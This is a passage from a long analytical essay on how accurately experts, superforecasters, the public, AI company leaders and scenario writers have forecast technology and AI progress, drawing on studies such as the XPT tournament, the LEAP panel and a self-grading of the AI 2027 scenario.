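Studies of technology forecasts are closer to AI, but most of them don't record who was an expert. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is an exception. It compares predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

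Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined a well-known list from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to long-term forecasting, so the two were outsiders on most of the list. A panel of technologists and futurists judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Albright attributes this higher rate to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967 and continued to do so. The study compares fields of technology and includes no rival list by practitioners.

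In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar pattern in 81 predictions for 2020. The predictions came from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated how fully each had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), and the average rating was 0.76. Predictions about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while predictions about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

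The test was fairly generous, because a technology counted if any country had a tested system by 2020, even if no army used it. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters, partly because they thought it unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy. They also did not count important technologies that everyone had failed to predict, which would include any unforeseen jump.

Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as a success only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted year. The margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and its target. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, that is seven and a half years, so the event has to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The difference in rules may explain much of the gap between this 14% and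 Kott and Perconti's 76%. If the technology in the example had arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success.

Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This distinction is useful for forecasting jumps, but being right eventually doesn't by itself show skill, because someone who predicts only safe developments will also see most of them happen.

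A related retrospective by Mullins, for the consultancy BryceTech, sorted forecasts in much the same way. It included only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). It classified them by nine attributes, including the method, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. The attributes did not include whether the forecaster worked on the technology, so this study also compares methods and subjects rather than people.

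Energy costs provide the most direct test of experts against trend lines. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six technologies against their costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from formal elicitations of specialists. Others came from four simple models, which followed either Moore's law, under which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, or Wright's law, under which they fall with experience:

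cost = first cost × (total production so far)^(−*b*)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−*b*). If that share is 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 51% (0.8³) of its starting level.

The models' 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow, and costs fell faster than the experts expected. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) questioned 163 specialists in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, and within about five years wind power had also become cheaper than those specialists expected.

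But the models also overestimated costs for five of the six technologies, so although their forecasts were closer than the experts', they did not predict the change of pace either. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the work, warns against generalising from six related technologies over ten years at most. The study supports giving weight to trend lines, but it included no outsiders, so it provides no evidence about superforecasters or economists.

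### Early predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) compared experts with non-experts on AI, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates were scattered over many decades and looked much like the non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Those from the 1960s and 1970s had already failed, and the recent ones followed much the same pattern.

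Armstrong and Sotala found that knowing whether someone was an expert was, at that time, almost no help in predicting which date they would choose for human-level AI. This did not surprise them, because psychologists had found that expert judgment works best on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and forecasting human-level AI has neither feature. Most of the predictions could not be scored because their dates had not arrived. For a prediction made in 2012, 15 to 25 years ahead means 2027 to 2037. The result therefore does not show that experts and non-experts were equally accurate, although it is often read that way.

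### Who foresaw chain reactions and powered flight

The usual stories about experts and abrupt technological jumps are about individuals. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934, before he knew which element could sustain the reaction. Physicists built the first reactor in 1942, and the first nuclear weapons followed in 1945.

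Szilard was an expert too, though people tell this as a story of an expert's blindness. Rutherford was also right about the method then in use, which took far more energy than it released. Even after the discovery of uranium fission in 1938, practitioners disagreed. By one account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% in early 1939. Szilard thought it likely enough that the research should be kept secret. Fermi went on to lead the team that built the first nuclear reactor. H. G. Wells, an outsider, had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, after reading a popular book by a chemist who studied radioactivity.

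In the case of powered flight, the sceptic was the outsider. Simon Newcomb, an eminent astronomer, argued in 1901 that carrying even one person through the air would require a new metal or a new force of nature. He published another sceptical article in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew. But practitioners were not reliable either. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Samuel Langley, who had been building flying machines since the 1890s, was confident enough to launch a full-sized one with a pilot in December 1903, but it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights' success.

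These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for how they ended. Suppose scientists dismiss 100 proposed inventions, and four of them later work. The scientists were right 96 times, but a book about famous inventions will include only the four mistakes. The same selection makes visionaries look more reliable than they were. Szilard's patent is famous because chain reactions work, and hardly anyone remembers the patents for machines that never worked.

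A fair test has to include false alarms. As the historical study of jumps suggested, the chance of a large, robust jump on any one measure may be around 1% in ten years. Imagine a forecaster who correctly warns of 80% of such jumps, but also issues a warning in 10% of the cases where none occurs. The chance that a given warning is right is

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 7.5%

That forecaster would appear in every history of the jumps and still be wrong more than nine times out of ten. To measure accuracy properly, researchers would have to collect forecasts before the outcomes were known, but following 100 measures for ten years would yield only about one large jump, which is too few to rank forecasters. Wise's study at least included failed predictions, and it found that predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions of no change.

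### When domain knowledge has helped

Experts' advantage is clearest when they are compared with laypeople. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about COVID-19's effects by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate and better calibrated, even when compared with only the most numerate quarter of the public, but they still greatly underestimated the pandemic's scale.

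The advantage shrinks when the outsiders are practised forecasters. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports two-week forecasts from volunteers, typically about eight with experience in disease modelling or a related field and about eleven without. For case numbers, the whole group's combined forecasts were slightly more accurate than those of either the experts or the non-experts alone. The experts' combined error was 6% higher than the whole group's, but with so few people these differences are uncertain.

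Specialists have added less to forecasts where a long public record already contains most of what they know. Anyone can extend a trend of falling solar prices, for example. When a trend is too short or too old to use, judgment may do better. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that people tended to predict cases of infectious disease better than mathematical models in three studies. In the two of those studies that covered COVID-19 deaths, the combined models predicted deaths better, perhaps because deaths largely follow from infections that have already happened. New technologies often have no record, so experts are the only source.

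Expertise in building a technology has not carried over to predicting its effects, which depend on buyers, laws and rival products. Expertise also hasn't protected people from relying too heavily on their own theories, as happened with the "hedgehogs", Philip Tetlock's term for experts who interpret events through one big idea. Arb suspected that expertise might help more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting politics, because forecasters have to understand how abilities change as models grow, but gave this only a 40% chance.

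A practitioner's best advantage in forecasting jumps is probably an experimental result that outsiders have not seen or understood. After Wilbur Wright's gloomy forecast of 1901, the brothers built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small wings and found that the published figures they had relied on were misleading. Their next glider, in 1902, flew well under control. By 1903 they had good reason to expect success, while Newcomb was still arguing from general principles. In early 1939, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed, which made a chain reaction look feasible. In both cases, the practitioners' forecasts deserved more weight after the experiment than before it.

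## How AI experts, superforecasters and the public have scored on AI progress

AI researchers see experimental results before other people do, which might help them forecast AI progress better than outsiders. The fullest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, argued over them in several stages and could then revise them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

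### Four AI results that surprised both groups

Four of those 38 questions concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

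| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, giving each actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But they were also too cautious, giving three of the four results no more than a one-in-four chance, including less than one in ten for the Olympiad medal.

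They could have anticipated this, because forecasters had recently underestimated progress on two of the same tests, MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) discusses forecasts that its author had commissioned for both. When the author checked the first of these in mid-2022, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible. AI experts the author had spoken to had also expected lower scores.

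### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Superforecasters partly made up for weaker forecasts on other topics by being more accurate than experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

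Experts therefore predicted more progress than superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. They may have known something about AI that superforecasters did not, or experts may tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, because there are only six results and the AI and climate forecasts came from different specialists.

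Superforecasters and experts both scored far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited the tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

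The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A planner therefore can't use these scores to tell whether the people most or least worried about AI are the better forecasters. A larger set of questions might still reveal a link, especially if more of them concerned rapid change.

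### One-year forecasts by people who expected fast progress

The XPT's participants forecast almost three years ahead. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts one year ahead, and 421 people answered. Most were fairly junior. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

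Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on several tests:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
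| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the best in the table partly because two opposite errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 immediately beat the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who had already answered. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 percentage points below the final score, and the median of those who answered after the announcement about 10 points above it, which implies forecasts of roughly 11% and 51%.

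This is a rare record of how forecasters react to something like a jump. They did not expect it, and afterward they slightly overestimated how much similar progress would follow. The second error was much smaller than the first, so in this case overreacting was better than ignoring the news would have been.

Some respondents, fewer than half, also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five tests and two further questions, about 77% of these ranges did contain it, which is good calibration by the standards of expert elicitation. But the respondents who gave ranges may have been more careful than the rest. They did worst on the revenue of AI companies, where only 58% of the ranges contained the true figure.

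The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated it. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

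But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

The survey's respondents did no better than chance at forecasting whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in the rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26 (lower is better). Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

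In the same survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 made higher forecasts for the next year's test results than the rest did, but they were no more accurate. Those who gave later dates scored slightly better, though a difference of that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

LEAP, the monthly survey that began in June 2025, has more senior members. Its organisers listed highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, industry staff who had worked on major models, and researchers at policy institutes. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 280 of the roughly 4,000 people listed had completed at least one survey by November 2025. People who agree to forecast may differ from those who don't, so the organisers reweighted the answers to match the original lists, and their main findings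 stayed the same. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. Panellists earn more for accurate forecasts.

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public expected 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, or expected slightly less progress. All of these groups expected much less than the leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. (The launch post *Introducing LEAP* also reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but that figure comes from the question with the disputed wording.)

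Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already exceeded some forecasts and come close to others. The results below come from the Forecasting Research Institute and from Todd, a LEAP panelist.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
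| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in human working time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts forecast a programming score of 33% for 2030, and a model reached it almost as soon as the survey had closed. METR published the 3.1-hour result on software tasks three days before the survey closed and almost eight months before the date the panellists were forecasting for.

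The programming result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score came from only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five, and a gain of two problems over the earlier models combined is less impressive than a rise from 7% to 33%. Even so, Todd later gave a score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast of 14% was clearly too low.

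LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows that a forecast can score well for the wrong reason. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, told the Forecasting Research Institute in an interview that he had noticed a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. Clay waits at least two years after publication, so any solution published after 2025 would miss the 2027 deadline. Mayland put the chance of a qualifying solution at 2%.

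AI solved one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Under the two-year rule, the solution can't count before late 2028, so the experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If a correct proof were enough, it would get 0.81. Choosing forecasters by that score would reward them for reading the rules, or for doubting an ability that AI turned out to have.

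For 2030, experts and superforecasters both gave median forecasts of about 20%. Mayland gave 40%, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that a solution might be 18 months away.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, asking panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is that of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture.

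The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', closing about half the gap between them. The superforecasters' median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

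About three-quarters of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The survey closed on 11 May, before most of the year's results in mathematics, so it can't show how panellists responded to them.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers for longer, though with separate samples instead of a fixed panel. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Much of the change came within 14 months. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected human-level performance one to five decades earlier than respondents had in the survey 14 months before. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers were learning from real progress or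 following the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone would not explain the first survey, whose median date was 45 years away.

These researchers' early record on narrower questions was good. The 2016 survey asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023 and found that, overall, AI had progressed about as fast as they expected.

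### The forecasts that failed in mathematics

AI researchers did much worse on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054, but AI did it 21 months after the survey.

A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers had ruled out an early solution. Suppose they thought the chance was the same every year. A 50% chance over 29 years then implies that the chance within 21 months, or 1.75 years, was

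1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) = 4%

The LEAP experts' forecast for 2027 was higher, at 10%, and Todd's own forecast for the same question was 7%. These numbers are low but not absurd. The stronger evidence against the researchers is that hundreds of other open problems were solved within weeks of the first. Bad luck on a single problem would not explain being surprised by all of those too.

Mathematicians were just as surprised, though they knew best how hard the problems were. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected short responses from mathematicians after OpenAI released its solutions on 6 October. Tim Santens had considered the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had applied one of his favourite techniques to two problems that had almost nothing in common. Knowing how hard a problem is for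 people seems to have helped little in predicting when AI would solve it.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd's October 2026 review of the previous 18 months concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

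Todd formally forecast faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored higher a year before that date. For three of the five forecasts that can be at least partly checked, the result fell within Todd's range. The other two forecasts were far too low. The wider economy was an exception to the general pattern of underestimation, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

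The ranking is one person's judgment, and the questions behind it overlap heavily because a single strong year for AI raises test scores, task lengths and revenue together. The ranking fits the XPT, where superforecasters did worse than experts on all four AI tests. It fits LEAP less well, because the two groups gave almost the same answers there about the Millennium Prize Problems and the length of software tasks. Any advantage the experts had in 2022 therefore seems to have shrunk.

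### Why most forecasts were too low

Ignorance of the field probably explains part of the gap in the XPT. In mid-2022 few people outside AI had used a capable language model, while researchers already knew how quickly such models were improving. Superforecasters have since caught up, which is consistent with their having lacked information that later became public. But ignorance can't explain why the experts also predicted progress that was too slow. There were also no systematic differences within LEAP between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. If forecasters had mainly lacked technical knowledge, the computer scientists should have stood out.

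Caution about trends explains more, because it affected every group. Todd describes one common form, which is to assume that early progress on a test will continue in a straight line, when it is often closer to doubling each year. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling gives 32%. The AI Digest respondents were similarly cautious about revenue, which they expected to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

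Forecasters would have done better by following the historical trend, but even that was sometimes too conservative. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The historical trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because progress might be speeding up. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks a new one reached about 12, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and by March Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

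The problem may have been the questions rather than the forecasters. Most of the AI questions with known answers are about tests, which companies work hard to score well on. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

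Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests now greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares the task lengths that test results imply with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If he is right, a forecaster who underestimated test scores might have been about right on useful work.

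This objection is strong against the programming and software results. It is weaker for revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for and which even unusually optimistic forecasters underestimated. It is also weaker for mathematics, because nobody had written the open problems as a test and people had failed for decades to solve many of them.

Finally, the results may come from one unusually fast period, which would flatter anyone who happened to be optimistic. The XPT figures show how much this matters. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four AI results gives the number of times more strongly the experts expected it. If the four results were independent, a planner could multiply these ratios:

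2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A planner who began with no preference between the two groups would then be 98% sure that the experts had the better picture of AI. But the same general improvement in language models caused all four results. If they count as a single event, the ratio is closer to 2.5 (the experts' average probability divided by the superforecasters'), and the planner should be only about 71% sure. The right level of confidence is somewhere between 71% and 98%, and probably nearer 71%.

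Forecasters were already too low on MATH and MMLU in 2022, two years before the speedup that Epoch AI dates to spring 2024, so a single fast period can't fully explain their underestimates. But the 2016 researchers' forecasts were about right up to 2023, and in the AI Digest survey the people with the shortest timelines scored no better than others, even in a fast year. The record supports giving AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on near-term AI progress, but it gives much less reason to favour whoever expects the fastest progress.

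More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91).

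## Company leaders, public commentators and AI forecasting systems

Organisers of panels and tournaments ask everyone the same questions, so they can compare forecasters directly. But much of what planners hear about AI comes from company leaders, commentators who write or criticise scenarios, and increasingly AI systems built to forecast. The leaders and commentators choose what to predict and how to word it, which makes their forecasts harder to score.

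### What company leaders know

Company leaders see their own models early and can sometimes provide figures that nobody else could. In early 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models were speeding up AI development by 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. If that speedup kept tripling every six months, it would soon outweigh every other factor. Amodei expected the effect to keep growing but described the result as "smooth exponentials". A planner can therefore trust him about the pace of progress without concluding that a jump is coming.

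This private information has limits. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that developers can test a model before release but don't truly know what it can do until a million people have it. Insiders may also misread what they see at work. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains within Anthropic were unambiguous, and that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. He may be right, but most of the evidence is inside the company.

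The same pressure gives leaders a reason to exaggerate. Investors will pay more for a company's shares if they expect its products to transform the economy soon, and engineers are more eager to join a company that seems close to a breakthrough.

Even an honest leader may have unrepresentative views, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI. Amodei told the Council that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic were among the first to recognise that models kept improving as developers used more computing power and data. People who doubted this had less reason to join them. Suppose 900 engineers are split equally between those who expect human-level AI within five years, those who expect it within fifty and those who never expect it. If AI companies attract 30% of the first group, 10% of the second and 2% of the third, they will employ 90, 30 and 6 engineers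 from these groups. About 71% of their staff will then expect human-level AI within five years, compared with a third of all the engineers, even though joining gave nobody new evidence.

Agreement among the staff of AI companies is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people chosen without regard to their views, because people who already believe in rapid AI progress are more likely to join these companies. They may still be right, and those who bet on larger models in 2019 have been right so far, which counts in their favour.

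### Company leaders' predictions and what happened

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council that in three to six months the world would be at the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" from the second prediction.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counts the 90% prediction as a miss. Amodei said in early 2026 that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Both can be right, because he hadn't said whose code he meant. Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, so a miss is the fairer grade. But for the heaviest users of AI, the prediction was much more accurate than that grade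 suggests.

Amodei also called the share of code written by AI "a very weak criterion". AI might write 90% of the lines, then all of them, and later do 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including testing and writing memos. Demand for engineers might fall by 90% only much further along. Anthropic had already passed the first stage when Amodei estimated the speedup from coding models at only 15 to 20%.

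An earlier prediction by Amodei turned out better. Patel recalled that in 2023 Amodei had expected that, within about three years, an AI system would be hard to tell from "a generally well-educated human" in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work, which had not happened.

Leaders can also be too cautious. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2025, to $9–10 billion, and Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. At the 2025 growth rate, annualised revenue would have reached about $53 billion by the end of September 2026 (9.5 × 10^0.75). Todd puts the actual figure that month at around $65 billion, so Amodei underestimated the company's growth even though he was among the people who knew its accounts best.

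By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows and judged only one correct. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so its results aren't a fair estimate of how often leaders are right. In Todd's broader but less formal comparison, company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

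The one prediction that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky in their long dispute over sudden progress, because the bet shows that he thought a gold medal more likely than Christiano did, and he may still not have thought it probable.

Grades also depend on how the judge interprets the prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site judged this by whether AI had displaced radiologists. It had not, and their number in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. But a technology can outperform people at part of a job without replacing them, so the headcount doesn't show whether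 Hinton was right about deep learning's ability.

Amodei's most important prediction has not yet been resolved. In March 2025 he said, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. Provided judges can agree on what counts as such a model, a 75% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06 if he is right by March 2029 and 0.56 if he is wrong.

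### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

Some commentators publish whole scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated figures, so the group could check its own work.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, give each result a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In simple cases the idea comes down to

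pace = time the scenario allowed / time the change took

In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, or about 0.33 times the predicted pace. When a predicted level hasn't yet been reached, comparing the gains gives a rough estimate of the pace. The scenario had scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace. But OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

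In February 2026 the authors estimated the overall pace at roughly 65% by combining categories of prediction. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method a worse guide. In July, with more data, they made a preliminary estimate of about 75%.

Even a single measure can show progress running ahead of or behind a forecast, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error.

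The overall figure of 65% implies later dates for the scenario. Its 2027 events were set 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so they would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected a later start because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly. After adjusting the 65% figure for this, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

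A pace of 65 or 75% is a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. As Todd points out, *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they should have expected the world to fall somewhat behind it. But the grading covers only the early part of the scenario, and almost any forecaster who extended the recent trend would have predicted better test scores and higher revenue in 2025. The distinctive claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will dramatically speed up AI research, and on that measure the world was behind the scenario. The authors say this is mainly because they lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025.

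### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

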